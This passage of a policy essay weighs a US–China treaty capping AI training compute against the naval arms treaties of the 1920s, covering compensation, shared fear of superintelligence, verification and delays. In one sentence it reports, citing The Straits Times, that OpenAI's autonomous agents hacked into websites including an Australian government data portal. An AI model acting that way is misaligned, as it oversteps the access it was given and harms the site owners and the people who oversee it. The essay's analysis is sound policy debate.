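China may not value the offer as highly as it once did. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can currently buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to develop its own. China may still want better chips, and the trade in rented computing suggests considerable demand. But if China's chip industry catches up, the United States will have less to offer in return for a cap.

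### Would China want compensation?

Japan wanted compensation in 1921 for accepting a smaller fleet. The proposed AI cap is equal for everyone, so China would not formally have to accept a lower limit than others. The cap is closer to the common upper limit that Japan wanted in 1934 than to the ratio of 1922.

But the two countries would start from unequal positions. If Trump is right about the American lead, American companies would keep better models than Chinese ones after training stopped. The United States might also have more chips to run them on. China could fairly object that an equal rule preserved an American advantage and ask for something in return.

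Scher and colleagues, by contrast, list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Both descriptions are accurate, because the cap would preserve some of the existing gap but prevent the United States from widening it. Hughes gave up a similar opportunity to widen a lead in 1921, and Katō Tomosaburō welcomed the limits because Japan could not win the race. China might reach the same conclusion, and then the United States would be the country asking for compensation.

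The negotiators of 1921 could also offer savings, because governments paid for battleships and had no civilian use for them. A limit on AI would impose costs on companies and their investors, and could delay useful products. The draft allows exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, among other things, but still predicts losses. Governments would need political or economic concessions to make up for the missing savings, unless they decided that the danger justified the losses.

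### Shared fear

The best case for a separate agreement rests on that danger. If Scher and colleagues are right, a superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the country that built it, whereas a battleship threatened only its owner's enemies. Each government would then have its own reason to stop, whatever it thought of the other's policy on Taiwan.

How much a government must fear catastrophe before it prefers a cap depends on its chances of winning the race. Suppose the gain from winning equals the loss from being beaten, and a catastrophe is ten times as bad as being beaten. A government with a 70 per cent chance of winning would then prefer a reliable cap if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 4 per cent, while one with a 30 per cent chance would prefer the cap even if it saw no risk at all. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the leading country's view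 of the danger matters most. Many experts cited by Scher and colleagues put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, which in this example would be more than enough for the leading government to prefer a cap.

There are signs of concern in both capitals. Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, and Trump has admitted that AI may be too powerful. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

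But Trump also calls the technology "almost completely good", and neither he nor Xi has publicly accepted a limit on training. Their actions fit a belief that AI is dangerous enough to discuss but too valuable to give up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan argues that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. That confidence probably also makes Trump less willing to accept a cap.

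The Cold War limits are only partly reassuring, because the superpowers could tolerate some cheating as long as each could still retaliate. Scher and colleagues do not think anyone can safely allow even one superintelligence. If they are right, a cap would have to work almost perfectly. Governments that feared superintelligence would have a reason to comply, but they would also be less willing to overlook a suspected violation.

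Companies make those suspicions harder to resolve. The governments that signed the naval treaty in 1922 also ordered the ships, but most advanced AI comes from companies, and a government might learn of a violation only after it had happened. The Japanese cabinet denied having ordered the attack at Mukden, but other countries still had to deal with the result. Beijing might not believe an American president who was equally sincere in denying responsibility for what an AI company had done.

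### Vetoes and delay

Linking a compute cap to a wider settlement would give more people a chance to block it. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, where the Four-Power Treaty came far closer to defeat in 1922 than the naval treaty did. VOA lists Taiwan, trade, Chinese investment and human rights as possible sources of pressure from Congress. A senator who supported a limit on AI might still vote against it if it came with a concession on Taiwan.

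Delay would also harm limits on AI more than it harmed the naval limits. A battleship design remained useful for years, and the naval treaty kept its value even though it took eighteen months to come into force. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the same delay would let developers do about five times as much with a given amount of computation. A delay of three and a half years, which is how long the Nine-Power Treaty took, would let them do about 47 times as much.

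These are good reasons to agree on a cap first and leave the larger disputes for later. But an AI agreement would be hard to protect from those disputes after it took effect. The naval ceilings were fixed until the end of 1936, so they remained in force without further co-operation. A compute cap would need frequent changes as training methods improved. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold for thirty days in an emergency, but Washington and Beijing would both have to approve a longer change.

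Either government could therefore use a quarrel elsewhere to block an adjustment, without breaking the agreement or announcing a link. If the threshold stayed the same while methods improved, the cap would weaken every month. Inspectors could also withhold approval for medium-sized training runs, which might include useful civilian work in the other country. This gives linkage a practical importance it did not have when Stimson wrote to Borah in 1932.

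The two governments could reduce the problem by having thresholds fall automatically unless both agreed to stop. A veto would then keep the cap tight instead of letting it weaken. The rate would be hard to choose because nobody knows how quickly training methods will improve, but a cautious schedule would leave less to bargain over during a crisis.

They could also confine the political bargain to matters that directly affect the cap: chip supplies, data centres in third countries and inspections of Taiwanese factories. Taiwan's status and most trade disputes could stay in other negotiations. This would be much easier than a general settlement, although Beijing and Taipei would still have to accept the same inspectors.
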